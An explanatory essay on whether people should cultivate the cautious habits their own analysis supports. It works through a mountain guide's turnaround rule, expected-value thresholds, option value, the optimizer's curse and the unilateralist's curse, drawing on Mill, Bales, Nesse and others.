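# Justification and motivation in cautious dispositions: should reasoners cultivate the caution their own analysis supports?

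## What is the difference between justifying caution and being moved by it?

A cautious disposition is a settled tendency to avoid, delay or check risky choices without working out each case. Some people have one by temperament. Others acquire one on purpose, by concluding that a kind of choice calls for care and then training themselves to take care without repeating the reasoning. A driver who never touches a phone at the wheel may have done this, and so may an investor who refuses on principle to borrow money to buy shares. Whether such training makes sense is a question for moral philosophy and for research on decision-making, and answering it requires distinguishing the reasons that justify caution from the reasons that move someone to be cautious.

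The justification of a choice or policy consists of the considerations that make it the right one. Motivation is what moves a person to choose as they do. The considerations that justify an action can be entirely different from those that motivate it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest because he hopes to impress Guinevere. His hope explains the campaigning but doesn't justify it, since Guinevere does not care about such things and marriage to her would make him miserable. Saving the rainforest may still be worthwhile, in which case there are excellent reasons for his campaign, though none of them motivates him.

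Lancelot is lucky that his motive leads him toward something worth doing. A person who trains a cautious habit deliberately tries to make their motives match what is worth doing.

### The argument

The argument for cultivating caution uses two more terms. First-principles analysis means working out what to do from one's aims, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Case-by-case calculation means doing that analysis afresh for each choice, at the time of choosing.

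1. First-principles analysis supports caution in a certain class of choices.
2. At the moment of choice, people apply that analysis unreliably.
3. A trained cautious disposition would bring their choices in that class closer to what the analysis supports than case-by-case calculation would.
4. So people have a reason to cultivate the disposition, although the disposition is not what makes their cautious choices right.

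Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because someone who calculates badly might train a habit that does even worse. Only evidence about people and their habits can settle which works better. The conclusion also asserts only a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of something without settling the matter. The pleasure of a cigarette, for example, is a pro tanto reason to smoke, but most people think other reasons outweigh it. Training takes effort and any habit will sometimes misfire, so a person could accept all three premises and still reasonably decide that the habit is not worth having.

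People sometimes defend a choice by pointing to their character, as in "I'm a careful person, I don't do that sort of thing". On the argument above, this explains the choice but does not settle whether it was a good one.

### A guide turns back at two o'clock

Suppose a mountain guide sits at home the evening before a climb and decides to turn back at 14:00, wherever the party has got to. She has done a sum. It uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The summit is worth 1 unit. On an ordinary late day, going on after 14:00 adds a 3% chance of a loss of 100 units, which is an expected loss of 3. Going on therefore comes to 1 − 3 = −2, against 0 for turning back. (The figures are stipulated. They do not come from accident records.)

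The next day the party is high on the ridge when the guide's watch shows 14:00, and she turns back. She is following a rule of thumb, a simple instruction that is usually right and easy to apply, without thinking about units or percentages. The calculation justifies turning back, but the rule, or by now the habit of obeying it, moves her to do it.

Changing the numbers shows that the justification for turning back lies in the sum. If the summit were worth 5 units to the party and everything else stayed the same, going on would come to 5 − 3 = +2, and turning back would be a mistake. The guide would still turn back at 14:00 out of habit, so the habit cannot be what makes turning back right.

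The example also makes premises 2 and 3 more concrete. Going on breaks even when the added risk is 1%. A guide who recalculates on the ridge, with the summit in view and a client pleading, may put the risk at 0.5%, which gives a result of +0.5 in favour of going on. Her arithmetic is correct, but her estimate of the risk is too low. Suppose she makes this mistake on one in five ordinary late days, and each mistake costs 2 units. She then loses an average of 0.4 units per ordinary late day compared with a colleague who always turns back when it is late. On some other late days, the snow is firm, the weather is settled and going on is the better choice, so the colleague is wrong to turn back. Premise 3 is true of these two guides only if he loses less on those good days than she loses on the ordinary ones.

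If the guide turns back and another party reports that night that the slope was sound, her caution may still have been justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective reasons, which apply to a person's circumstances as she understands them, from objective reasons, which apply to the circumstances as they are. In one of its examples, someone who does not know how thin the ice is has a subjective reason to tread carefully, even if the ice turns out to be solid. The guide's 3% likewise reflects what she could know at home, so one sound slope does not show that it was wrong.

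### What caution is not

Caution does not require risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. A risk-averse person will give up some expected value to avoid a gamble. If the added risk were 0.9%, going on would be worth 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 on average, but a risk-averse guide might still turn back because so small an average gain does not, for her, make up for the small chance of disaster. This preference need not be an error. The guide in the example turns back because going on is worse on average, and someone indifferent to risk would do the same.

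Timidity is a fault. The timid guide turns back even when she puts the added risk at only 0.2%, the summit is worth the full 1 unit to her, and she has no special distaste for gambling. By her own estimates, going on is worth +0.8. A cautious disposition, like any simple rule, will also make a guide turn back on some good days, so occasionally missing a summit does not prove timidity. A timid person holds back out of proportion to the dangers over the whole run of cases.

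Caution also includes preparation, not just holding back. A cautious climber looks for what might go wrong, starts earlier, carries a rope and asks someone who was on the route last week. After preparing, they may take a larger risk than a timid climber would consider.

### Three questions about one choice

Much of the confusion about cautious habits comes from mixing up three separate questions: what makes turning back right, how the guide should decide, and what she should feel.

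A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it when deciding. For the guide, it is the comparison of expected values. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide, and hers is to look at the watch. Comparing expected values does not settle whether she ought to feel uneasy at 13:50. Unease may be useful if it gets the party ready to move, and harmful if it makes them clumsy on the descent.

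Utilitarians hold, roughly, that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, or "utility", overall. Motives can also be judged by their effects, as the English reformer Jeremy Bentham did when he called them good or bad only on account of their tendency to produce pleasure or pain. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, pointed out that the view that an ideal utilitarian would have one overriding desire, to maximize utility, is not based on applying this test to motives at all. By this test, a guide's plain dislike of being high up late in the day could be a better motive than a desire to maximize expected value, if it gets more parties home.

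### From Mill to Bales

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and they needed these distinctions to answer critics who asked how anyone has time to work those consequences out. Most of the tools for describing the guide's case come from this dispute, but the case does not depend on utilitarianism, since the guide's units could stand for anything she cares about.

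In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill accused his critics of confusing "the rule of action with the motive of it". He held that a man who saves another from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment, though his motive affects what we think of him. To the objection that people have no time to work out the consequences before they act, Mill answered that humanity has had its whole past to learn how actions tend to turn out, and has stored the results in "secondary principles" such as the rules against murder and theft. He thought these rules could be much improved, but that this was no reason to skip them and test each act directly against the first principle. He thought it necessary to go back to the first principle only when secondary principles conflict. He compared relying on secondary principles to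 using the *Nautical Almanack*, the book of astronomical tables that sailors use to find their position. Navigation rests on astronomy, but sailors take the tables to sea "ready calculated" instead of working them out on the voyage.

The guide's 14:00 is calculated in advance, like the figures in an almanac, but the comparison fails in two ways. An almanac gives the right figure for each date, while the guide's rule gives the same answer for every late day, good or bad. Sailors also do not have to train themselves to overcome a strong wish to ignore the almanac. The almanac example therefore supports storing the results of analysis, but that is not enough for the argument for a trained disposition.

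Mill's discussion of lying argues for training a feeling because of its effects. A lie will often get a person out of a momentary embarrassment, yet Mill counted the cultivation of "a sensitive feeling on the subject of veracity" among the most useful things our conduct can achieve, and its weakening among the most hurtful. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill, but wanted people to recognize them openly and fix their limits so that they would not spread.

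Mill did not want to separate motive from justification entirely, however. He singled out "abstinences", the things people refrain from doing although the particular act might do some good. He thought it unworthy of an intelligent person not to know that such an act belongs to a class that would do harm if people practised it generally, and that this is the ground for abstaining. Turning back from a summit out of caution looks much like an abstinence. A guide who follows Mill may skip the calculation at 14:00, but she should know that there is one and roughly what goes into it.

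The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick treated the choice of method as a separate inquiry from the choice of moral standard. He began his account of utilitarianism in *Methods of Ethics* by complaining that people used the word for several distinct theories with no necessary connection between them. He then argued that ordinary morality has a utilitarian basis, and only afterward asked what method of determining right conduct would follow in practice from accepting that basis. He thought "the most obvious method" was to compare all the foreseeable pleasures and pains of every alternative in each case. That wording leaves room for other methods, and a person who has settled on the standard still has to find out which method to use.

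By the 1960s the old complaint about time had grown into a family of arguments against act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these arguments fail because they rest on a confusion between an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for making decisions. Bales (1973), *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish-language essay on the same thesis, goes through the arguments in detail. The simplest is that a bystander who stops to compare the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has, in effect, already chosen not to rescue him. A stronger version alleges an infinite regress, which the guide's case illustrates well. She can go on (A) or turn back (B). Working out which is better is a third option (C), and it uses up daylight. A consistent calculator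 must therefore consider whether to do C, but considering that is a fourth option (D), and so on.

Defenders such as the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had appealed to rules of thumb. Critics answered that a person must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or look at the case on its merits, so the regress starts again. Part of a reply is in Smart's observation, which Bales quotes, that people acting from habit do not deliberate, let alone decide. This is one reason to speak of cultivating a disposition and not merely of adopting a rule, since a person with a rule can still ask whether to apply it today, while a habit, when it works, prompts the cautious act before that question comes up.

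Bales allowed that the arguments might succeed against calculation as a method. They would still not count against the claim that right acts are the ones with the best consequences, because that claim does not commit anyone in advance to a particular way of finding such acts. Nobody trapped in a burning building calculates his mass before jumping, and nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are of no practical help. With a true account of what makes acts right, people would at least know what to look for. They could also judge a rule of thumb by whether accepting it increases the number of acts that are right by that account.

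Premise 3 of the argument for caution relies on a measure of this kind, with one adjustment. Bales was defending a theory about *actual* consequences, which nobody can know in full beforehand. The guide's standard is *expected* value, which a clear-headed person with good figures could sometimes work out on the spot. The gap between criterion and procedure is therefore narrower for her, and the argument depends more on premise 2, the claim that people on ridges are seldom so clear-headed. Bales offers no support for that claim, and he admitted that he did not know how anyone could pick out the best act in every case. He does show that the two halves of the conclusion are consistent, since a person can have good reason to use a procedure that is not what makes her choices right.

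The same structure appears outside ethics. If a gun's sight is misaligned, the best instruction for a shooter who wants to hit the target may be to aim two feet to its right. That instruction is useful only because the sight is off, and it becomes a bad one once someone repairs the sight. On this view, the 14:00 rule corrects for a known error in judgment on the mountain. The view also suggests reserving explicit calculation for decisions that are important enough to justify the effort and slow enough to allow it, such as those the guide makes during the evening at home or the choice of a career.

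Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses "indirect utilitarianism" for views that separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. R. M. Hare's view is one example, and it places the two on different levels of moral thinking.

### The objections

Critics of the argument can object that the habit is redundant, since a person who understands the analysis already has everything she needs to be careful. They can also call it incoherent, because a guide who turns back when her own calculation favours going on violates the standard that was supposed to justify her rule. A third objection, which the philosopher Michael Stocker raised against modern ethical theories in general, is that living by motives that do not match one's reasons is alienating. Finally, the habit may do harm if it spreads to choices the analysis never covered or persists after the facts behind it have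 changed.

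## When does first-principles analysis recommend caution?

Premise 1, the claim that first-principles analysis supports caution in a certain class of choices, still needs an argument, even though none of these objections applies to it. Anyone who fears that the habit of caution will spread too far also needs to know where the class ends. Even without a special dislike of risk, expected value favours caution when a precaution's burden is small compared with the loss it prevents, or when a choice is hard to undo and waiting would bring useful information.

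### When a precaution is worth its cost

A person is deciding whether to take a precaution that costs c and would completely prevent a loss of L. They put the probability that the danger is real at p.

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | costs c | costs c |
| Go without | costs L | costs nothing |

With the precaution, the cost is c either way. Without it, the average cost is p × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when c is less than p × L, or, dividing both sides by L, when

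p > c/L.

For the mountain guide, c is the summit's value of 1 unit, which she gives up by turning back, and L is the loss of 100. Her threshold is 1/100, the same 1% break-even point as before, and her estimate of 3% is well above it.

The derivation gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. A loss of 100 counts exactly a hundred times as much as a loss of 1.

Most precautions reduce a loss without eliminating it. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who studies how evolution shaped the body's defences, covered this case in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), comparing the burden of a defence with the expected reduction in harm. In the formula above, L then becomes the part of the loss that the precaution removes. Suppose the time lost by carrying a rope counts as 1 unit of loss, and the rope would cut the damage from a fall from 100 units to 60. The rope removes 40 units, so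 the threshold rises to 1/40, or 2.5%, and at a 3% risk the rope is still worth carrying. If it removed only 25 units, the threshold would be 4%, and at the same 3% risk the party should leave it behind.

Johnson et al. (2013) call the general idea error management. When probabilities are uncertain and one error would do more harm than the other, it can be a good strategy to lean toward the less harmful one. Their example is the smoke alarm, which engineers deliberately make oversensitive. Leaning this way does not require a false belief, though. The guide can correctly think that the slope will probably hold and still turn back. If she also inflates the risk "to be safe", she counts the same consideration twice. If her honest estimate is 0.4% and she triples it to 1.2%, she turns back on a day when going on was worth 1 − 0.4 = +0.6.

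### Why most alarms are false

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applied the threshold to an animal that hears a noise and might run from a lion. Running burns 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so if running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. He concluded that 99% of the times it runs will be false alarms, and that these false alarms are normal.

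The 99% false-alarm rate is too high as a general figure because it describes only noises exactly at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1%. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are much more likely to be lions. In the long run, the share of its flights that are from a real lion equals the average probability of a lion across all the noises that make it run. That average is at least 1%, so at most 99% of its flights can be false alarms.

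Nesse gave a fuller treatment in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). In his example, a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories and an unprotected attack does harm equivalent to 300,000 on average, so fleeing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. He then assumed that the loudness of harmless noises and of dangerous ones follows two overlapping bell curves, and calculated how often the best possible system would give a false alarm.

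| Share of noises that come from real danger | Distance between the averages of the two curves | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| 10% | 2 standard deviations | 89% |
| 10% | 4 standard deviations | 65% |

In the first case the animal runs from 99.3% of harmless noises, yet only half of its alarms are false, because half of the noises are dangerous. Most alarms are false when responding does the animal little harm compared with the danger itself and real danger is rare among the things that resemble it. Better information lowers the share of false alarms, as the last row shows, but most are still false. These cases are illustrations. Nesse wrote that he could not find real data on how danger signals and background noise are distributed for any biological defence.

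Over a hundred ordinary late days at a 3% risk, the guide would turn back every time, and on about 97 of them the party would have come down safely anyway. Missing those 97 summits is a real loss, but the rule is worth following because going on every time would gain 100 units and lose about 300.

A high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a precaution is sensible. Nesse questioned the common ban on parking beside fire hydrants, since the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If a day's parking is worth $10, the ban is worthwhile only if a parked car would add more than $1 million to the damage from a fire. He suggested that towns might be safer if they put parking meters beside the hydrants and gave the revenue to the fire department. The threshold includes the cost of the precaution, so it can count against taking one.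 Critics of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for regulating uncertain dangers, complain that the principle leaves out this cost.

Many precautions are also a matter of degree, such as how early to start a climb or how many times to check a knot. The best amount is the point at which a little more would add as much burden as it prevents in harm. Nesse illustrated this with a defence of strength x that imposes a burden of 0.05x and leaves a remaining harm of 1/(x + 0.1). The total of burden and harm is lowest, at about 0.44, when x is about 4.4. Three units too much defence raises the total to 0.50, while three units too little raises it to 0.75. Someone who cannot hit the best amount exactly should therefore aim a little high. For fever near the top of its range, however, it is safer to err on the side of too little, because a very high temperature can cause seizures.

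The threshold shows how sensitive an alarm should be, given someone's aims, but not whether the alarm people are born with, or one they have trained, is set anywhere near that level. The analysis therefore doesn't endorse human anxiety as it is. Nesse's models also concern reproductive fitness, which is not what most people want out of a choice. Still, there is some evidence that too little anxiety is bad for people by their own standards. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites epidemiological findings that people with a low tendency to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people with a moderate one, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults. Those findings are correlations, and the same paper puts the lifetime prevalence of anxiety disorders at about 15%.

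### Paying to wait

The calculation so far treats each choice as now or never. Often a person can put it off, and then it matters whether the choice can be undone.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argues that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will reduce its net benefits in certain important cases, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the activity. This result does not depend on risk aversion. The standard example is wild land that someone wants to develop. If the owner leaves it alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build now and then learn that the land was worth more wild, they cannot get it back.

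A two-period example shows where the extra value comes from. An irreversible project pays 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 8 with probability 0.4. Waiting one period costs 1 and reveals which outcome would occur.

| | Good case (0.6) | Bad case (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then act only in the good case | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The project has a positive expected value if the person goes ahead today and a higher one if they wait until tomorrow. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1 in both cases and avoids the loss of 8 in the bad case, so it is a precaution with c = 1 and L = 8. It is worthwhile when the probability of the bad case exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%, and here that probability is 40%. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the person should go ahead today if waiting would lower the payoff by more than that.

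Waiting is also pointless if the person learns nothing from it. They would face the same gamble a period later, and the 1 lost by waiting would reduce the project's value from 2.8 to 1.8. In the intermediate case, the answer may arrive in time, and the person goes ahead anyway if it doesn't. Waiting then beats acting now only if the chance of the answer arriving in time is above 1/3.2, or about 31%.

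Waiting, the cautious course, can also lead someone to pursue a project they would otherwise drop. With the probabilities swapped, so that the bad case has a 60% chance, acting now is worth 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, and a person who had to decide today would drop the project. If they can wait, the project is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so they would keep it.

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, says this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting. The chapter stresses that the decision rule "is still based on expected values".

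How much this matters in practice is less clear. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for instance by counting the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa and found that respondents implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year's chance to learn equal to more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements. The first study estimates a forest's value and the second is a small survey of stated preferences, so they give little reason to expect an effect of any particular size elsewhere. The Costa Rican result does suggest checking the main estimate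 before refining the value of delay.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Few choices are as simple as the project in the example, and people outside economics tend to use option value as a rough guide. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) is an influential account. Schubert and Garfinkel wrote it for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It discusses decisions such as whether the movement should ally itself with a political party, grow large, or relax its standards of honesty. It compares hard-to-reverse decisions to dyeing a white cloth black, which is easy to do but hard to undo.

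They define the option value of a possible choice as the expected value of having that choice available. The reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B is the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. If returning would cost 4 units, reversibility is 1/4. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. Direct cost means the cost of the switch itself. For a developed national park, it would include demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the tax the businesses there would have paid.

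The definition lets us calculate how irreversible an action must be for waiting to be better in the two-period example. Suppose a person who acts now hears the bad news as soon as they would have by waiting, and can then pay a fee to cancel the bad outcome. Acting now is worth 6 minus 0.4 times the fee, and waiting is worth 5. Acting now is therefore better if the fee is below 2.5, so a project can be worth starting today even if it is quite expensive to undo.

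Schubert and Garfinkel's primary considerations are reversibility, the direct cost of making a change, and "core expected value", which is what a strategy is worth if one never switches out of it. They list risk aversion as a secondary consideration and remark that the standard view in their movement is that altruists should not be risk-averse. They also note that people are usually most uncertain about the decisions that are hardest to reverse, because they have rarely tried them before. This uncertainty is a reason to do some research or run a small trial first.

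The case for keeping options open has several limits. A large enough core expected value can outweigh any concern about reversibility. Being able to reverse a strategy adds nothing if people are already certain what it is worth, or so uncertain that they could never learn more. Keeping options open is also less useful to a movement that will not last long, or whose best opportunities are brief.

According to one of their arguments, a group that keeps getting the chance to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually if the probability of doing so each time never falls below some minimum, however small. At 2% a year, the chance that it has taken the step is about 64% after 50 years and 87% after a century. An individual who faces the same temptation every week is in a similar position. Getting the analysis right once does not protect them unless something keeps them from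 giving in each time the temptation returns.

### Replies to option-value arguments

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, accepts the account but thinks people often apply it too simply. They tend to argue that they should hold off on a step because it is irreversible and they can always take it later. He replies that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that an action's effects may fade on their own. If campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it, other priorities may push the issue back down the agenda. In the two-period example, acting now is better than waiting if the loss of 8 would shrink to less than 2.5 on its own.

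Delay can close options too. MichaelA points out that it often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes means missing the only opportunity to take it. In the example, the person should act now if the chance that the project disappears while they wait exceeds about 37%. The OECD finds irreversibility on both sides in climate policy, since governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions or to reverse the warming that builds up while they wait for better science. In such a case, people can't decide simply by avoiding the irreversible step, and they have to compare the two losses.

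MichaelA adds that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the action to become more worthwhile. Otherwise they will face the same decision, or a worse one, knowing no more than before.

The value of keeping an option open also depends on what its later holders would do with it. Some people argue that even if humanity's future might turn out badly, preventing extinction keeps the options open, since later generations could always choose to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* answers that in the worst futures the people in charge would be unlikely to have the ability or motivation to make that choice. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes a similar criticism but grants that option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". In the two-period example, the case for waiting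 assumes that the person will drop the project if the news is bad. If they have grown attached to it and would press on regardless more than about 69% of the time, waiting is worse than acting now.

A reader commenting on the same post observes that the argument works best when the person keeping the options open is also the one who will use them, though even then people can lose their ideals or become selfish. The guide is in this position. Option value supports turning back, because a party that gets down safely may be able to try again. If there is an even chance that they will come back and reach the summit, turning back loses half a unit on average instead of a whole one, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%.

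Option value, however, counts against fixing 14:00 the night before. By the time the guide reaches the ridge, she will have seen the snow and the weather, which a rule fixed at home can't take into account. Giving up the option makes sense only if she would use it badly often enough to outweigh the benefit of what she has learned on the way up.

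## Why not calculate every choice from first principles?

If the guide learns so much on the way up, she could work out the choice again on the ridge instead of following a rule she fixed at home. But the calculation takes time and attention that she needs for other things, and it may give the wrong answer. These are separate problems, though people often confuse them. A faster computer would solve the first but might not help with the second.

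Suppose one in ten of the guide's late days is good, with an added risk of only 0.2%, so that going on is worth +0.8. On the other nine, going on is worth −2, as before. A guide who always turns back scores 0, while one who calculates perfectly, without losing any daylight or attention, gains an average of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 units per late day. Calculation can add no more than that here, so if the lost daylight and distraction outweigh it, always turning back is better even for a guide who never makes a mistake.

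Suppose that calculating takes no time or effort, but that she sometimes goes on when she shouldn't. If each mistake loses her 2 units, the mistakes outweigh the gain from calculating once she makes them on more than about 4.4% of ordinary late days. At the earlier rate of one in five, she loses 0.36 units on average and gains only 0.08. If half of all late days were good, however, she would gain 0.4 and lose 0.2, so she would do better to calculate despite the mistakes.

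### What calculating costs

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave an extreme example of how long calculating from first principles can take. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check whether 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent, because it would have to go through about 1.4 × 10⁴² items. The article calls these items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to label each of the 140 beliefs true or false.

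A choice on a mountain is a much smaller problem, but the person making it can keep only a few things in mind at once. The same article cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the figure as low as four. Comparing three possible routes by snow, exposure and length already gives the guide nine things to remember.

These costs are a good reason not to calculate at 14:00, but a weaker reason not to calculate at all, since she could have done it the evening before. Calculating then would avoid these costs more easily than it would avoid errors.

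### Mackie's six reasons

The philosopher J. L. Mackie listed six reasons why utilitarians do not recommend calculation as a decision procedure. Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, quotes the list, which in brief runs:

1. People usually lack the time and energy to calculate.
2. Even when they have both, they usually lack the information.
3. Their own interests and affections distort their judgment of particular cases.
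4. Someone who works out the right choice may be too weak-willed to make it.
5. A decision that is right in itself may encourage wrong ones that look like it.
6. A practical morality that asks too much of people will not get even rough compliance.

Of these problems, only the shortage of time and energy concerns the effort of calculating. Missing information and self-interest make the answer wrong, and weakness of will keeps people from acting on a right one. A guide may correctly calculate that she should turn back and still go on because a client is pleading with her. Better figures would not help her, but a habit of turning back might. She may also forget to count the precedent she sets. If a junior guide sees her go on at 14:20 over perfect snow, he may do the same next week over bad snow.

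Chappell uses the list to argue that a rough calculation in favour of violating someone's rights is almost always mistaken, and that the true expected value of the violation is therefore very negative. The argument also depends on his stated premise that the rule against the violation is far more reliable than the calculation. That is easy to believe of the rule against murder, which has a long record, but less obvious for a turn-back time that one guide worked out at home.

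Mackie's reasons are also general observations about people, with no figures for how often people who calculate each choice go wrong or in which direction. A guide's self-interest distorts her judgment towards going on when she gets a bonus for each summit, and just as much towards going down when she is tired and has dinner waiting.

### What a cost-benefit analysis needs

The psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that researchers on decision-making take the merits of cost-benefit analysis for granted and neglect those of moral rules. Their main complaint concerns "closed-world assumptions", which are decisions about what information and which inferences count as relevant to a choice. Someone must make these decisions before a cost-benefit analysis can begin.

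In a laboratory problem, the experimenter decides which considerations count. In the footbridge problem, for example, a participant can push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save several other people, and the story stipulates that the push will work. Nobody could be sure of that on a real bridge, and a participant who refuses to push may be drawing on what they know about real bridges. Bennis, Medin and Bartels argue in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, a reply to their critics, that researchers cannot call such a choice irrational unless they and the participant have limited the problem to the same considerations.

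The analysis then needs estimates of everything inside the boundary. Bennis and colleagues accept that these will never be complete, but they don't think this makes the analysis useless, since pollsters also work from samples. A sample is useful only if it is unbiased, however, and they think the research gives little reason for optimism that people's estimates of costs and benefits are.

Bazerman and Greene (2010) objected in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* that this was an argument for better analysis. They argued that a wise cost-benefit analysis can include fairness, precedents, unintended consequences and even moral rules, and that the remedy for biased inputs is unbiased ones. They warned that the opposite conclusion could be dangerous if people adopted it wholesale. They also saw no evidence that following moral rules generally leads to better results than carefully attempting a complex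 analysis. Bennis and colleagues replied that there was no evidence for the reverse either. Both complaints seem fair, and they leave the general question undecided.

One exchange comes closer to evidence. Bazerman and Greene mentioned that patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion are much more likely to make utilitarian judgments. Bennis and colleagues replied that such patients often keep their ability to weigh costs and benefits but still make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This suggests that being able to calculate costs and benefits is not enough to choose well, although brain damage may impair their decisions in other ways too.

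Bennis and colleagues argue that natural selection, cultural evolution and personal experience can shape a rule to reflect costs and benefits that nobody could list for an analysis. If generations of guides in one valley have turned back at 14:00, their rule may reflect afternoon rockfall that a newcomer has never seen. The guide who chose her own 14:00 turnaround time the night before lacks this advantage, because her rule reflects only what she considered. She also assumed a closed world when she decided to weigh only the summit and a fall.

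Schwartz (2010), in *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation*, agreed that the closed-world conditions almost never hold and that without them cost-benefit analysis "often substitutes counting for thinking", but he thought the same limits applied to decision-making in general. A reasoner who switches from a calculation to a rule still has to work out what matters.

### The option that looks best

Even unbiased estimates can mislead. Suppose someone must choose among three options, each with a true value of 0. They estimate each one separately, and their errors follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If they pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.85 on average, even though the option is worth 0.

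*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error was favourable, and choosing the highest estimate favours both. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even though the average error across all the options is zero. This bias grows with the number of options. When all the options are worthless, the average winning estimate is about 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

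The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. The next table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. They come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper had put the disappointment at a spacing of 1 at only 0.22.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
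|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A choice can disappoint without being a bad one. If three options are all worthless, for example, picking one over another loses nothing. When the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest estimate is still the best guide to which one to take, though it exaggerates how good that option will be.

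The exaggeration leads to bad choices when some options are better understood than others. Suppose the guide knows that turning back is worth 0 and is considering an unfamiliar route that is really worth −0.5. If her error has a standard deviation of 1, the route will look better than turning back 31% of the time. If she considers three such routes, at least one will look better 67% of the time. The more routes like these she considers, the more likely she is to find a bad one that looks better than turning back.

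Knowing little about an option can make it look better in the same way. Suppose she knows that a familiar route is worth 0.5, and an unfamiliar one is actually worth 0. If her estimate of the unfamiliar route has a standard deviation of 0.5, she will rate that route above the familiar one 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, she will do so 40% of the time. So an option that looks surprisingly good is often one she knows little about.

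In these examples the uncertain option is the bold one, but it can also be one that seems cautious. A man who compares twenty untested health supplements and buys the one with the most impressive results is also selecting for luck, though he probably thinks of himself as careful. The optimizer's curse supports scepticism about surprising estimates, including those of how much a precaution will help.

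Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate for its own likely error, using a prior probability distribution for the true values. This works on paper if the prior is right. Yakov Ben-Haim's lecture notes *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025) raise the practical difficulty: "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf here is a probability density function.)

### When anyone can act

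The same kind of selection happens when several people judge one option. Suppose any one of five people can take a harmful step that would affect them all, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so somebody takes the step 41% of the time. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the step goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With twenty people at 10% each, that is 88%.

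Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, stress that everyone in the model wants what is best for the group and makes unbiased estimates. But whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic person, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done so, yet the country had almost no wild rabbits before then. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

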